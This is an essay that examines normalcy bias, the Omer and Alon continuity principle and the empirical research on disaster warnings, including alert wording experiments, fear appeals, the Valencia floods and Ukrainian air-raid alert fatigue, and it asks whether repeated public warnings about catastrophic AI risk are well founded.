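# Public warnings about catastrophic AI risk and normalcy bias

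## Normalcy bias, the four-stage model and its application to AI

Normalcy bias is the tendency to disbelieve or play down signs of disaster. Elia Zedeño showed it on September 11, 2001. She was on the 73rd floor of Tower 1 of the World Trade Center when she heard an explosion and felt the building lurch as if it might topple. She shouted to ask what was happening, and later said she had wanted someone to shout back that everything was fine. A co-worker screamed "Get out of the building!" Zedeño reached for her purse, then walked in circles looking for things to take, picked up a book, and kept looking. Once she started down, she took more than an hour to reach the ground and never felt in a hurry.

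In *How to Get Out Alive*, a *Time* article, Ripley (2005) told Zedeño's story alongside the results of a study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, based on interviews with nearly 900 survivors. On average they waited six minutes before starting down the stairs, and some waited half an hour. About 1,000 people shut down their computers first. Disbelief does not explain all of the delay, because some people were helping colleagues, some were disabled, and many in Tower 2 were following instructions to stay where they were, which might have been good advice in another skyscraper fire. Zedeño is a clearer case, because she stopped to collect her things even though she had felt the building move and had been warned directly.

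Two Israeli psychologists, Haim Omer and Nahman Alon, defined normalcy bias in 1994 as underestimating either how likely a disaster is or how much it would disrupt. A householder who accepts that a flood is coming but expects to be back at work on Monday shows the bias, and so does a neighbour who thinks the forecast is wrong. Disaster researchers also use the term for the reluctance of whole populations to leave before a hurricane. One of them, Michael Lindell of Texas A&M University, told Ripley that the reaction is reasonable on its face, since most people are never in a disaster.

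Writers on AI safety have since applied both the term and Omer and Alon's remedy to catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. An AI system is "advanced" here if it matches or surpasses human abilities, in a narrow field or in general.

### The continuity principle and the four stages

Omer and Alon wrote about disaster management as a whole, of which warnings are only one part. Their central rule, the continuity principle, is that everyone who manages a disaster or treats its victims should try to preserve three kinds of continuity, or restore them after a break. People should be able to go on doing what they normally do (functional continuity), stay in touch with those close to them (interpersonal continuity), and keep a sense of who they are and where they come from (historical continuity). The rule applies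 to individuals, families, organisations and communities. A school would be following it if it kept classes and teachers together during an evacuation and resumed lessons in a sports hall.

Omer and Alon thought that two misconceptions lead people away from this principle. One is normalcy bias, which leads officials to expect little disruption and so make no plans for bridging it. The other is what they call abnormalcy bias, or underestimating how well people cope with disaster, for instance by expecting panic. An official who expects panic withholds tasks and information from people who could have used them.

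The same official can hold both biases, even though they sound like opposites. *Normalcy Bias*, an entry in an online reference on cognitive biases, paraphrases Omer and Alon's explanation that authorities keep quiet about a danger both because they think it unlikely and because they think people could do nothing useful with the information. Ripley found something similar in aviation. Mac McLean, who had studied plane evacuations for 16 years at the Federal Aviation Administration, believed that more detailed safety briefings could save lives, but airline representatives kept telling him that they did not want to scare passengers.

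Some evidence suggests that people cope better than such officials expect. *Feelings, Thoughts, and Behaviors During Disaster* describes the largest interview study of its kind, in which 125 survivors of disasters in several European countries recalled how they had reacted. Fear was common, but the behaviour survivors mentioned most often was supporting other people and trying to save lives. They spoke an average of four years after the event, mostly in focus groups, and may have remembered their behaviour as better than it was.

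The four stages describe how to apply the principle before, during and after a disaster. During preparation, before any particular threat appears, officials publicly acknowledge that a disaster could happen and plan for it. At the warning stage, as a threat approaches, they issue what Omer and Alon call "timely, repeated, and unambiguous warnings and instructions". At impact, the plans take effect, and emergency services, rescue teams and relief workers act together. In the aftermath, agencies provide supplies and aid until people have regained some stability. Preparation and warning do the most to counter normalcy bias because they come while people can still doubt that anything will happen.

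Psychiatrists had already divided disasters into phases. In *Individual Reactions to Community Disaster* (1951), J. S. Tyhurst described overlapping periods of impact, recoil and post-traumatic reaction. According to *Military Psychiatry and Disasters*, Glass extended Tyhurst's scheme to five phases, with a threat period and a separate warning period before the impact. Dividing a disaster into stages helps organize advice but doesn't show that the advice is good.

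In 2002, Pamela Valentine of the University of Alabama at Birmingham and Thomas Edward Smith of Florida State University published a later version, the "disaster continuity care model". Many people who know the four stages probably know them from Wikipedia's article *Normalcy bias*, which cites Valentine and Smith. An archived version from about 2014 calls for "clear, unambiguous, and frequent warnings" at the warning stage, and for helping the public to understand and believe them.

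This wording differs slightly from the 1994 advice. It replaces "repeated" with "frequent" and omits both "timely" and the instructions. Omitting the instructions seems the most serious change. A flood warning that names a road to take also shows people how to respond, but a reader who knew only the later wording could easily conclude that it is enough to say alarming things clearly and often.

Omer and Alon's original advice rested mostly on reading and experience. They were reserve officers in the mental health service of the Israel Defense Forces, and in that role they helped to coordinate the agencies that dealt with victims of the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired missiles at Israeli cities. *The new authority and the continuity principle* (Belinson, 2024), a post on Omer's website written in his voice, describes an extensive literature review that he undertook to find guidelines for protecting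 people in terrorist attacks or total war. He had already reviewed what psychiatrists knew about battle trauma from the First World War to the Yom Kippur War. Omer and Alon also cite field research on floods and on the eruption of Mount St. Helens, so their advice has some basis in how people respond to natural hazards.

However, the 1994 paper is a review. Omer and Alon did not compare the effects of single and repeated warnings, so the paper cannot show how much repetition adds to clear wording, or how much either adds to good instructions. According to Belinson, Omer kept the principle simple because extreme stress leaves no time for complicated psychological models. That is a good reason to keep a rule of thumb short, but it does not show that the rule works.

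### Where the 80% figure comes from

The sources do not support the claim, often repeated online, that about 80% of people show normalcy bias in a disaster. If that were true, it would make a strong case for loud and frequent warnings.

The Wikipedia entry of about 2014 contains no percentage. Later versions give the 80% figure and cite Gizmodo's *The frozen calm of normalcy bias*, a short popular science article from 2013. But that article gives a figure of about 70%. It adds that 10–15% of people "freak out" and another 10–15% act appropriately, so a reader who subtracts those two groups from the total could get anything from 70% to 80%.

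Gizmodo lists four publications at the end, including Omer and Alon's journal and *Time*, without saying which one supplied the percentage. It most likely comes from Ripley, who wrote in *Time* that 10–15% of people stay calm and act efficiently, another 15% or less become hysterical, and the vast majority do very little. She gave no figure for the majority, and took her description of them from the British psychologist John Leach, who had called them "stunned and bewildered" in a 2004 article. Tyhurst had estimated before Leach that most disaster victims were in such a state.

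A figure of 80% does appear in a popular account of Leach's work, *They lived to tell the tale*, which The Week extracted from Ben Sherwood's 2008 book *The Survivors Club*. It credits Leach with a "Theory of 10-80-10", in which about 10% of people handle a crisis calmly, about 10% lose control of themselves, and the 80% in between are too stunned to reason well.

*Survival psychology* (Leach, 2011), which does not give the 80% figure, is about what happens to the mind when disaster strikes and shortly after, not about disbelief in warnings. Leach describes a paralysis that he traces to failures of attention and working memory under threat. His cases include passengers who sat still in a burning airliner at Manchester airport in 1985, and a parachutist with more than 2,300 jumps who died because he never opened his reserve after his main canopy failed. A number of other jumpers have died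 the same way. A parachutist in that position is very unlikely to doubt that he is in an emergency. Leach suspects that he cannot retrieve the right action from memory. Counting him as a case of normalcy bias confuses what people believe about a threat with what their minds can do in the seconds after it arrives.

The 80% figure looks doubtful even as an estimate of how many people freeze. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* cites evidence that 15% do, and distinguishes this from the much stronger claim that survivors are generally passive. About half of the 125 European survivors said they had reacted calmly and rationally. In a laboratory experiment that Ripley describes, the psychologist Daniel Johnson asked people to carry out simple but unfamiliar tasks under pressure, and about 45% stopped moving or speaking for 30 seconds or more. These figures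 measure different things in different settings, and none measures how people respond to a warning, so they don't support any percentage for normalcy bias. The belief that four in five people are helpless in a disaster is close to what Omer and Alon meant by abnormalcy bias.

### From disaster management to AI

Normalcy bias entered discussions of AI partly through Wikipedia. *[LINK] Normalcy bias*, an undated post on LessWrong, a web forum where people have long argued about the dangers of AI, copied the opening of the Wikipedia entry and recommended the bias as a useful one to quote. At least one reader complained that a bare link to a fairly popular bias did not deserve its own post.

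On its page *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, lists normalcy bias first among the reasons why people find it hard to believe that AI could wipe out humanity. It repeats the 80% figure, mentions people who do not take shelter from a tornado and people who kept shaking hands in the early days of COVID, and then states, "This is currently happening with AI". It also recounts the six-minute wait and the 1,000 computers of September 11. It credits these to Gizmodo, but the Gizmodo article does not contain the numbers, which match those in Ripley.

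The misplaced credit matters less than the inference. PauseAI uses the behavior of people in burning buildings and in the path of storms to explain why others reject an argument about a future technology. Events in the tower soon showed who was right, but the argument about AI is still unsettled. The same page also offers a more ordinary explanation for the disbelief: many people have predicted the end of the world, and all of them have been wrong so far. Doubt based on those failed predictions may not be a bias, and PauseAI cites them when it asks its supporters to be patient with doubters.

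The page's Challenger example fits a different problem. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer, predicted that the space shuttle would blow up if its seals failed, and he fought to stop the launch in 1986. Telling the public more often would not have helped, because the managers who overruled him already had a clear warning from someone who knew the hardware, and they had the power to act on it.

Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), cognitive scientists at Carleton University in Ottawa, also focus mainly on decisions inside organisations. Their paper, *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, reviews some twenty biases that could distort judgments about AI. They say normalcy bias comes from expecting events to unfold as they normally do, even when there are signs that they won't. They suggest that it could lead people to underestimate how much AI will change their lives. It could also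 make them easy targets for scammers who fake the voice or image of a relative in trouble, because people assume such things happen only to others. People might also devote less thought and fewer resources to large-scale disasters than would be rational. If a new system turned out to be unsafe, users might be slow to notice and policymakers slow to change the rules.

These are conjectures. Roy-Stang and Davies started from existing lists of biases and the literature. They propose experiments for many of the other biases, but none to test whether normalcy bias affects opinions about AI in the way they describe.

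As a remedy, Roy-Stang and Davies quote Omer and Alon on timely, repeated and unambiguous warnings, and refer readers to Valentine and Smith for the rest. They then make the quite modest recommendation that AI safety organisations working on societal resilience could develop emergency protocols in step with what leading AI companies and governments are already arranging. Their example is the if-then commitment, a developer's promise to take certain precautions if its model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability. Such commitments belong to preparation in Omer and Alon's scheme. In their closing list of remedies, Roy-Stang and Davies also call for clear and repeated warnings "in disaster contexts", which most naturally means when a disaster is under way or close. They do not propose a mass campaign to tell the public repeatedly that AI might kill everyone, and they largely leave it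 to other researchers to study how governments and charities could present information to a wide audience.

In the same paper, Roy-Stang and Davies also give a reason to be wary of such a campaign. People tend to believe what they have heard many times, whether or not it is true, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. They point out that someone who keeps seeing headlines about extinction may come to believe in the danger regardless of the evidence, just as someone who keeps hearing from companies that their products are safe may come to believe that. This complicates the advice to repeat warnings. If repetition persuades people of false warnings as readily as true ones, its success doesn't show that a warning was right, and campaigners need to establish that by other means.

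Whether Omer and Alon's advice applies to AI depends on two questions. The first is whether timely, repeated and unambiguous warnings change what people do in floods, storms and fires, where researchers can count who left and who stayed. The second is whether that finding, if it holds, carries over to catastrophic AI risk, which has no earlier disaster to learn from.

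## From hearing a warning to acting on it, and what clear wording changes

Omer and Alon advise officials on what to say and when, but people can receive a clear, early warning and still do nothing. Mileti and Sorensen (1990), in *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings*, reviewed more than 200 studies for the US Federal Emergency Management Agency to find out why some warnings work and others fail. They described the response as a series of steps. People have to hear the warning, understand it, believe it and see that it applies to them. Most also check it with other people or sources. Then they decide what to do, and do it if they can.

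People drop out at every step between receiving a warning and acting on it. *The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) describes a tornado warning on English-language radio that missed the people of Saragosa, Texas, who listened to Spanish-language stations. One person who hears a flood warning may picture a wall of water, while another who hears the same warning may picture ankle-deep runoff. Someone else may believe the warning but assume the water won't reach her street. A family may decide to leave, then stay to look for a missing pet.

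Normalcy bias, as Omer and Alon use the term, occurs in the middle of this series, where people judge whether the warning is true and whether it concerns them. Someone who stays home because they never got the message or have no car does not show the bias. A count of everyone still at home when the flood arrived would not separate these people from those who did show it.

How much each step matters depends on how many people drop out at it. In an invented example, a flood threatens a town of 1,000 people, and 950 of them (95%) receive the warning. Of those, 855 (90%) understand it, 513 (60% of the 855) believe it, and about 257 (half of the 513) think it applies to them. If 70% of that last group are able to act, about 180 people, or 18% of the town, protect themselves.

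Buying enough sirens to reach everybody would raise the share of the town that acts to only 19%. Raising belief from 60% to 90% instead would bring it to 27%. Gains at several steps multiply, so a better message could have a large effect through modest improvements at each. A message that lifted understanding to 95%, belief to 75% and the feeling of being addressed to 70% would lead 33% of the town to act.

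People can skip steps. Mileti and Sorensen mention a teenager who joins an evacuation to party with friends in another town and an older woman who leaves only because her daughter insists, neither of whom needs to believe the warning. The shares also depend on one another, since seeing a neighbour load her car makes it easier for people to believe a warning and to feel that it applies to them. The evidence for the steps is uneven. Most of the studies that Mileti and Sorensen reviewed relied on simple correlations, and few looked at why some people never hear a warning.

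Lindell and Perry's model, which draws on later research, gives more weight to what people think of the action itself. In this model, people have to settle a series of questions: whether there is a real threat that needs their attention, whether they need to protect themselves, what they could do, which option is best, and whether they have to act now. Someone who can't answer one of these questions tends to stop and look for information before going on to the next. A warning that settles only whether the threat is real leaves people to answer the other four questions themselves.

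### Milling, or checking before acting

Disaster researchers call this checking "milling". PreventionWeb, a website on disaster risk, traces the word to the sociologists Turner and Killian, who described people milling about while their group works out how to behave. Mileti later used it for how people seek and share information after a warning. According to the National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), people mill regardless of the hazard or how the warning reaches them, which creates a "response gap" between the first alert and the first protective action. People also use this time to gather their families and prepare to leave, so not all of the delay comes from doubt.

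In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent an alert to phones across the state about an incoming ballistic missile. When researchers later asked residents what they had done, most said they had looked for more information instead of taking shelter at once, according to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*. They could not have known the alert was false, and a real missile would have left them only minutes.

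Researchers disagree about what such delays mean. If people check because they would rather not believe the warning, milling is an example of normalcy bias. Lindell and Perry cite research showing that people routinely try to keep seeing their surroundings as normal despite evidence that they are not, and Elia Zedeño, in the World Trade Center, wanted someone to tell her that everything was fine. But people may also check because a siren or a one-line message gives them too little information to act on. Leaving home takes money and effort, and sometimes it is a mistake.

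The pattern of who checks suggests that much of the checking comes from a lack of information. According to Mileti and Sorensen, people check more when the first warning lacks detail or comes only once, and less when they already know the hazard. They also check more when they feel personally at risk, which we wouldn't expect if they were playing the danger down. Lindell and Perry conclude from the research literature that poor responses to disasters come more often from inadequate information than from faulty thinking.

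This doesn't mean that every delay is reasonable. An observer can't easily tell whether someone is calling to find out if the flood is real or to be reassured, and the caller may want both. Even a sensible search for information can be fatal. Lindell and Perry describe people who alternate between unclear messages and fresh inquiries until it is too late to protect themselves. In hurricanes, many people put off leaving until the last minute because they forget how much the weather and traffic will slow them down. So the length of a delay isn't enough to show that people were biased. One would also need to know what officials had told them and what they were still trying to find out.

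### Why officials expect panic

Officials with what Omer and Alon called abnormalcy bias fear the opposite reaction, that a warning will cause panic. Mileti and Sorensen found that this almost never happens. Panic requires an enclosed space, an immediate and clear threat of death, and too few exits for everyone to escape in time. A burning nightclub may meet these conditions, but a town with six hours' notice of a flood does not. Lindell and Perry also called panic rare 22 years later. In *The social psychology of public response to warnings*, Mileti and Peek (2000) studied warnings of nuclear power plant accidents, where one might expect more panic. They too found that people's responses depend on what the warning says and how it reaches them.

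Some emergency managers have decided against a public warning because they feared panic. Others have cut their messages to a few words because they thought longer ones would confuse people or lose their attention. Mileti and Sorensen think that brevity suits toothpaste advertisements but not emergencies, when people want to know a great deal. If a warning is too short, people ask friends and neighbours for the rest, and may be wrongly told, for example, that the south side of town never floods.

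### What an alert needs to contain

Mileti and Sorensen advise officials to cover five things in a warning: what the hazard is and what it can do, what people should do about it, where, by when, and who is issuing the warning. Each has to be specific. "Get to high ground" is poor advice because people disagree about what counts as high, but everyone in town can picture ground higher than the top of City Hall. Lindell and Perry note that officials who tell people to boil their water often forget to say whether this includes water for ice, brushing teeth or washing vegetables.

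A warning can be unambiguous without being a confident prediction. Officials often can't know which buildings an earthquake will bring down, or whether a bomb threat is genuine, and Mileti and Sorensen want them to admit it. In one of their examples, officials announce that they can't know whether there is a bomb in a skyscraper, and that they have decided to clear the building as if there were. People who hear this know both how uncertain the danger is and that they should leave.

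The most detailed tests of such wording concern the text alerts that American authorities send to every mobile phone in an area. Bean, Liu and colleagues (2014) studied these alerts in *Comprehensive Testing of Imminent Threat Public Messages for Mobile Devices*, when the limit was 90 characters. They ran eight experiments in which volunteers read alerts about imaginary disasters and then answered questions about what they understood, believed and would do. They also held focus groups and surveyed residents of Boulder, Colorado, about a real flood.

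In one experiment, 468 people read either a complete alert or a version that lacked one of the five elements. The table gives the share in each group who scored above the median.

| Version of the alert | Knew what to do | Grasped the danger | Thought people might be hurt | Wanted to check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 52% | 55% | 50% | 46% |
| No instruction | 17% | 60% | 54% | 66% |
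| No description of the hazard | 47% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| No place | 59% | 53% | 44% | 50% |
| No time | 58% | 68% | 54% | 40% |
| No source | 64% | 70% | 62% | 40% |

Leaving out the instruction did the most harm. Those readers understood the danger about as well as the others, but they didn't know what to do about it, and more of them wanted to look for information before acting. Without a description of the hazard, readers were less likely to grasp the risk or to think that anyone might get hurt. Leaving out the source, place or time made no clear difference to understanding or checking, and some scores even rose. The result for the source is surprising, since people might be expected to ask first who sent a message. The experiment may understate how much place and time matter, because the disaster was imaginary and readers did not have to work out whether their own street was in danger.

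In another experiment, 155 people in a laboratory each read one of four alerts: the standard 90-character alert, an improved one of the same length, one of 140 characters, or one of 1,380. Of those who read the longest version, 80% scored above the median for understanding and believing the message, compared with 33% for the standard alert, and 29% scored high for wanting to check first, compared with 54%. The 140-character alert did no better than the improved 90-character one. *Milling and Public Warnings* (Wood, Mileti and colleagues, 2017), by largely the same team, also reports that longer messages made people less inclined to search for confirmation.

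This result supports Mileti and Sorensen over the advice to keep warnings short, though with only about 40 people per version, the exact percentages are uncertain. Some focus-group participants disagreed. One thought nobody would read a whole paragraph while fearing a nuclear explosion. Even professional emergency managers preferred the 140-character message to the 1,380-character one, though they conceded that only the longer message held enough information to keep people as safe as possible.

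People also fill the gaps in short alerts with what they already believe. Bean and colleagues wrote alerts about a radiation release, a gunman in a shopping mall and a tsunami. When the alerts were 90 characters long, 28% of readers scored above the median for understanding the radiation alert, compared with 51% for the tsunami alert. This was presumably because most of the volunteers lived in California, where people already knew what to do about a tsunami. At 1,380 characters, the differences in understanding were no longer statistically significant. Warnings therefore need to explain unfamiliar dangers more fully than familiar ones.

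Bean and colleagues tried adding a map to help people see that an alert applies to them. A map that marked both the danger area and the reader's position raised the share who scored high for taking the risk personally from 48% to 64%. A map without the reader's position did slightly worse than no map. The standard phrase "in this area" was evidently too vague, because more than a quarter of the people in Boulder who received the flood alert in September 2013 thought it was meant for someone else. Residents also interpreted "proceed to higher ground" in very different ways.

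Who sent the warning mattered less. Of five agencies, a state emergency agency initially did best, but its advantage in how well readers understood the warning and how personally they took the risk disappeared once Bean and colleagues adjusted for differences between the groups of readers. In Boulder, people rated how believable their sources were from 1 to 6. Local agencies averaged 5.61, national agencies 5.53, and state officials and family or friends 5.38 each. With scores this high, disbelief in the source can hardly explain much of the delay. However, the interviews took place at least nine months after the flood, when people knew the warnings had been right.

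American authorities have been slow to apply all this. *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Olson, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) found that only 8.5% of the alerts it examined contained all five elements. The limit rose to 360 characters in 2019, and alerts of that length are more often complete. *The Complete Message is the Best Message* (Sutton, Olson and colleagues, 2025) then tested alerts built from a standard set of phrases. Readers understood and believed these more than the usual alerts, even when the usual alerts were complete, and felt more able to follow the instructions. So completeness helps, and how officials phrase each element seems to matter too.

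### From good intentions to behaviour

Nearly all of these results concern what people understood or said they would do. Studies of whether clearer warnings change behaviour have had more mixed results.

Weather services, which used to give only a storm's expected wind speed, have begun to describe the damage it is likely to cause. *The influence of impact-based severe weather warnings on risk perceptions* describes a 2015 experiment in which half of the participants read a warning of this kind about an imaginary windstorm and half read a traditional one. Those who read about the damage felt more threatened and concerned, and had a better idea of what the storm could do, but they were no more inclined to act than the others.

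The same thing happened with real weather. In the field experiment in *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making*, researchers randomly assigned people to receive warnings with or without a description of damage as storms approached. The description did not lead more people to change their behaviour, but a shorter interval between the warning and the storm did. In a *Point-by-point response to the reviews*, the researchers concede that no very severe weather occurred and that they studied only wind, over a short period in winter. They also say that their warnings added rather little information, and that richer descriptions in stronger language might have had more effect.

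Applied to the invented town, a description of the damage seems to raise the shares in the middle of the series without changing the last ones. Someone may be convinced that tiles will fly off the roofs and still go to work, because she has to or because nobody has told her what else to do.

*Effectiveness of wireless emergency alerts for social distancing against COVID-19 in Korea* (Yeon, Kwak and Chung, 2022), a study of people's actual movements, seems at first to contradict the finding that instructions matter most. Korean authorities sent more than 41,000 phone alerts about COVID-19 during 2020. The study divided them into "warning" messages, which reported new local cases and where those patients had been, and "guidance" messages about general precautions. It compared the weekly number of each type with foot traffic in Ulsan, a city of about 1.15 million. People moved about less in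 weeks with more warning messages, while guidance messages showed no significant link. News coverage was more strongly associated with staying at home than either type of message.

But the guidance was mostly advice to wear masks and wash hands, which people can follow while walking around town. That advice was also very familiar by then. The authorities sent more warnings when more people fell ill, so residents may have stayed at home because of the outbreak itself, which they could follow in the news. The study is better evidence that people respond to specific news about their own neighbourhood than that they ignore instructions.

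People responded more directly in a small British pilot where the action was easy. Heydon, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024, *Reconceiving Domestic Burning Controls*) gave 50 owners of stoves and fireplaces a system that asked them not to light a fire when the local air was bad. Of those who received an alert during the two-week pilot, 74% lit fewer fires or burned for a shorter time. However, they had agreed to try the system, and skipping a fire is much easier than leaving home before a flood.

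### Fear and the sense that one can do something

When calm descriptions don't move people to act, those issuing a warning may try to frighten them instead. Psychologists call such messages fear appeals and have studied them for decades, mostly in health campaigns against things like smoking. They find that the effect of a fear appeal depends a good deal on efficacy, the belief that a recommended action works and that one can carry it out.

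The best-known account is the Extended Parallel Process Model of Kim Witte, a communication researcher. SBCC Implementation Kits' guide for campaigners, *The Extended Parallel Process Model*, explains that feeling threatened motivates people to act, but they act only if they are confident that they can take the protective measure and that it will reduce the risk. Frightened people who lack this confidence tend to deal with the fear instead of the danger, for example by avoiding the subject or deciding that the campaigners are exaggerating. On Witte's account, the warning itself causes this denial by alarming people without giving them anything to do, though to an outsider it might look like a clear case of normalcy bias.

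In 2000 Witte and Mike Allen pooled the existing experiments on fear appeals. They found that strong fear appeals persuaded people more than weak ones, and that behaviour changed most when a frightening message also made people feel strongly that they could act effectively against the threat. Frightening messages that did little to make people feel this way produced the most defensive reactions.

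In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues published a larger meta-analysis with more favourable results for fear-based messages. It covered 127 papers and more than 27,000 people, and the average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the middle of the group to about the 61st percentile. Messages worked better when they included statements about efficacy, but they had some effect without them, and Tannenbaum and colleagues identified no circumstances in which fear backfired.

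Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok had reached a stricter conclusion in 2013. They included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and then measured behaviour, which left very few. In those, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. A frightening message may well change what people say about a danger without changing what they do about it, which would reconcile the two results. For anyone who wants people to take protective action, the stricter conclusion is more relevant, though it rests on much less data.

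Studies of actual hazards also suggest that fear is not enough to make people act. In Boulder, Bean and colleagues found no relationship between how frightened people felt and how soon they began to avoid the flood areas. *Risk Communication Emergency Response Preparedness* describes telephone surveys of 400 residents in each of four years between 1995 and 2012, in a community next to petrochemical plants. Residents' views of sheltering indoors, the recommended action, and of what others expected of them predicted whether they intended to do it. Their opinion of Wally Wise Guy, a character who advertises sheltering in place, was also a better predictor than how threatened they felt, which did not predict their intentions.

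Threats of punishment worked no better than plain information in *Tale of Seven Alerts* (Lambropoulos, Yousefvand and Mandayam, 2021). In the survey, 854 Americans said how they would use their phones in an imaginary weather disaster after an alert asked them to keep the network free for rescuers. Plain information led to the largest cut in video and other heavy use, and an alert that threatened punishment had the lowest rate of full compliance. The request was for other people's benefit, so the result may not carry over to warnings about one's own safety.

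Fear seems to help when the danger is close, as the field experiment with real storms suggests, and when people can do something effective about it. A campaigner who cannot offer such an action has much less reason to expect a more alarming message to work.

### A vague warning and a late one

In March 2002, six months after the attacks of September 11, the US government introduced a five-colour chart showing the risk of terrorism, from green for low to red for severe. For the next nine years the national level was always yellow or orange. Officials used red only once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain after police there uncovered a plot to blow up airliners.

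A change from yellow to orange usually gave the public almost none of the five elements that Mileti and Sorensen recommend. People learned that the government was more worried, but rarely what might happen, where or when, and officials usually told them to stay vigilant while carrying on as normal. Some warnings were more specific. In August 2004 officials named particular financial buildings in New York, Newark and Washington. In February 2003 they suggested that households keep duct tape and plastic sheeting in case of a chemical attack. Many people mocked the advice, but it gave the public something specific to do, and shoppers quickly bought large amounts of tape and sheeting.

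Lindell and Perry's model suggests that when a warning gives no place or deadline, people have little reason to look for answers right away, so they monitor the situation and wait. In 2011, after nine years of a standing warning, the government replaced the colours with bulletins that describe the particular threat where possible, recommend steps to take, and expire on a set date. The bulletins were closer to what disaster researchers had recommended in 1990. Nobody can tell from this history how many people would have prepared if the earlier warnings had been better, because there was no comparison group and there were few attacks to prepare for.

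The floods in the Spanish province of Valencia on October 29, 2024 show a different failure, in which the alert to people's phones came too late. By about 7:30 a.m., the national weather agency had put parts of the province under a red warning for rain, its highest level. The University of Valencia had already cancelled the day's classes. The regional government did not send the phone alert until 8:11 p.m. By then water had been pouring through several towns for an hour or more, and people had drowned in their cars, in garages and on ground floors. More than 220 people died in the province.

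Phone alerts do the first step very well, reaching nearly everyone within minutes, but this one arrived too late for that to help much. If only 10% of the people who believe a warning and feel addressed by it can still act, instead of 70%, the share of the invented town that protects itself falls from 18% to under 3%, a drop that no improvement in wording could make up for.

The wording was also poor. The alert asked people to avoid travelling in the province because of heavy rain. It did not mention a flood or tell people to go upstairs, which was what those on the ground floor most needed to hear. An investigating judge later criticised both its lateness and its content. The water came down a ravine from the hills, and some of the worst-hit towns had seen hardly any rain that day, so residents who looked outside to check the warning would have seen a dry street.

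Officials often hold back a warning until they are surer of it. Mileti and Sorensen advise them to issue it early, state how uncertain it is, and revise it as they learn more. But in the field experiment with storms, people responded less when the event was still some way off. Valencia had an early warning, and many people went to work anyway. The warning was about rain across a wide area, and nobody followed it up during the afternoon by telling people in particular towns that a flood was coming and that they should get upstairs.

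## Whether the response fades when warnings are repeated

In Valencia, the first alert was sent to people's phones more than twelve hours after the red warning for rain, and more messages during the day might have saved lives. In Ukraine, people in some regions get ten or more air-raid alerts a day and many no longer take shelter, so more messages seem unlikely to help much.

Officials can repeat a warning by sending the same message through several channels, sending updates as an event unfolds, or issuing repeated alerts about a danger that lasts for months.

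Using several channels helps people to hear a warning and to believe it. In The Media Line's *Missile Barrage, Endless Sirens*, an Israeli official explains that missile alerts go out by siren, phone, television, radio and internet. Al-Monitor (2026) also describes a radio frequency that stays silent until an emergency, for observant Jews who switch off their phones on the Sabbath. Using more channels probably also shortens milling, the checking that people do before they act. Someone who hears a siren can confirm it within seconds by finding the same warning on her phone. Mileti and Sorensen's finding that people check more when a warning comes only once fits this explanation.

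Updates give people new information. According to The Jerusalem Post, Israelis get a general warning 10 to 20 minutes before a missile threat, a siren about 90 seconds before it, and a final message that the event is over. The first warning gives people who walk slowly time to get near a shelter, and the siren signals that they should go in. In Myers JDC Brookdale's survey of 1,000 Israelis, *Preferences and Protective Spaces among the Israeli public* (2026), about two-thirds said they waited for the final message before coming out.

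When alerts continue for months, each one adds little to what people already know. Habituation is psychologists' term for responding less and less to something that keeps recurring. Lambropoulos and colleagues warn that people habituated to alerts may ignore them without reading them. Warning fatigue is a weakening response caused by the number or duration of warnings, whether or not they were accurate. It differs from the cry-wolf effect, in which people stop responding because earlier warnings proved false.

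Omer and Alon recommended repeated warnings for the stage when a threat is approaching, so they probably had several channels and updates in mind. Their advice offers little guidance on a warning that lasts for years.

### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

The best evidence on how people respond to months of repeated alerts comes from the first year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023) measured how people moved when an alert reached their phones. Two Ukrainian companies had built the alert app with government support, and the same warnings went out by siren and on Telegram. An alert gave only the region, the type of threat, and when it began and ended.

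Van Dijcke and colleagues combined location data from about 17 million phones, roughly 60% of those in the country, with the times of 3,256 air-raid alerts between mid-March and the end of September 2022. For each alert, they calculated how far phones in the region moved in every minute from ten minutes before it to thirty minutes after. They then tested whether the average distance jumped when the alert arrived, a method economists call an event study. If people had been reacting to something else, such as rumours of an attack, they would probably have started moving earlier.

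Movement was steady before the alerts and rose sharply after them, as people hurried to get out of danger. This response was strongest between March and June and much weaker from July to September. It faded in towns and, to a lesser extent, in the countryside.

People who move less after an alert are not necessarily less safe. Someone who ran to a distant shelter in March may have found a good basement next door by August. Van Dijcke and colleagues checked for this using altitude, which phones also record. In the first two months, phones dropped in height after an alert, which suggests that people were going underground. By the later months this drop had almost disappeared, though it should have continued if people had merely switched to closer basements.

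People may also have begun to shelter at home. Ukrainians know the "rule of two walls", which is to keep at least two walls between themselves and the outside. Van Dijcke and colleagues therefore looked separately at phones that stayed at least 100 metres from home around the time of the alert and at phones that were on the move throughout. The response faded in both groups about as much as in the whole sample. They add that the government was already publicising the rule in mid-March, so people did not discover it over the summer.

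This test is weaker than the one for basements. A person 100 metres from home may well be in an office with plenty of walls. Phones that keep moving for the whole period belong to people who didn't stop to shelter, so that group excludes some of those who responded. People can know about the rule for months before they tire of the basement and start relying on the rule instead. Staying in the corridor is less safe than going to a proper shelter, but it is still a response to the alert.

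A third possible explanation, that people learned from false alarms which alerts to take seriously, doesn't seem to account for the decline. Van Dijcke and colleagues calculated how many alerts in each area had been false over the previous 3, 7 and 14 days, and compared areas above and below the median. The response faded about as quickly in areas where the alerts had been more accurate.

Van Dijcke and colleagues compared people by how long they had spent under alert in the previous 21 days. In March and April, people with more and less exposure responded similarly. Later both groups responded less, and the drop was larger among people with more exposure. The researchers conclude that fatigue was the main cause of the decline.

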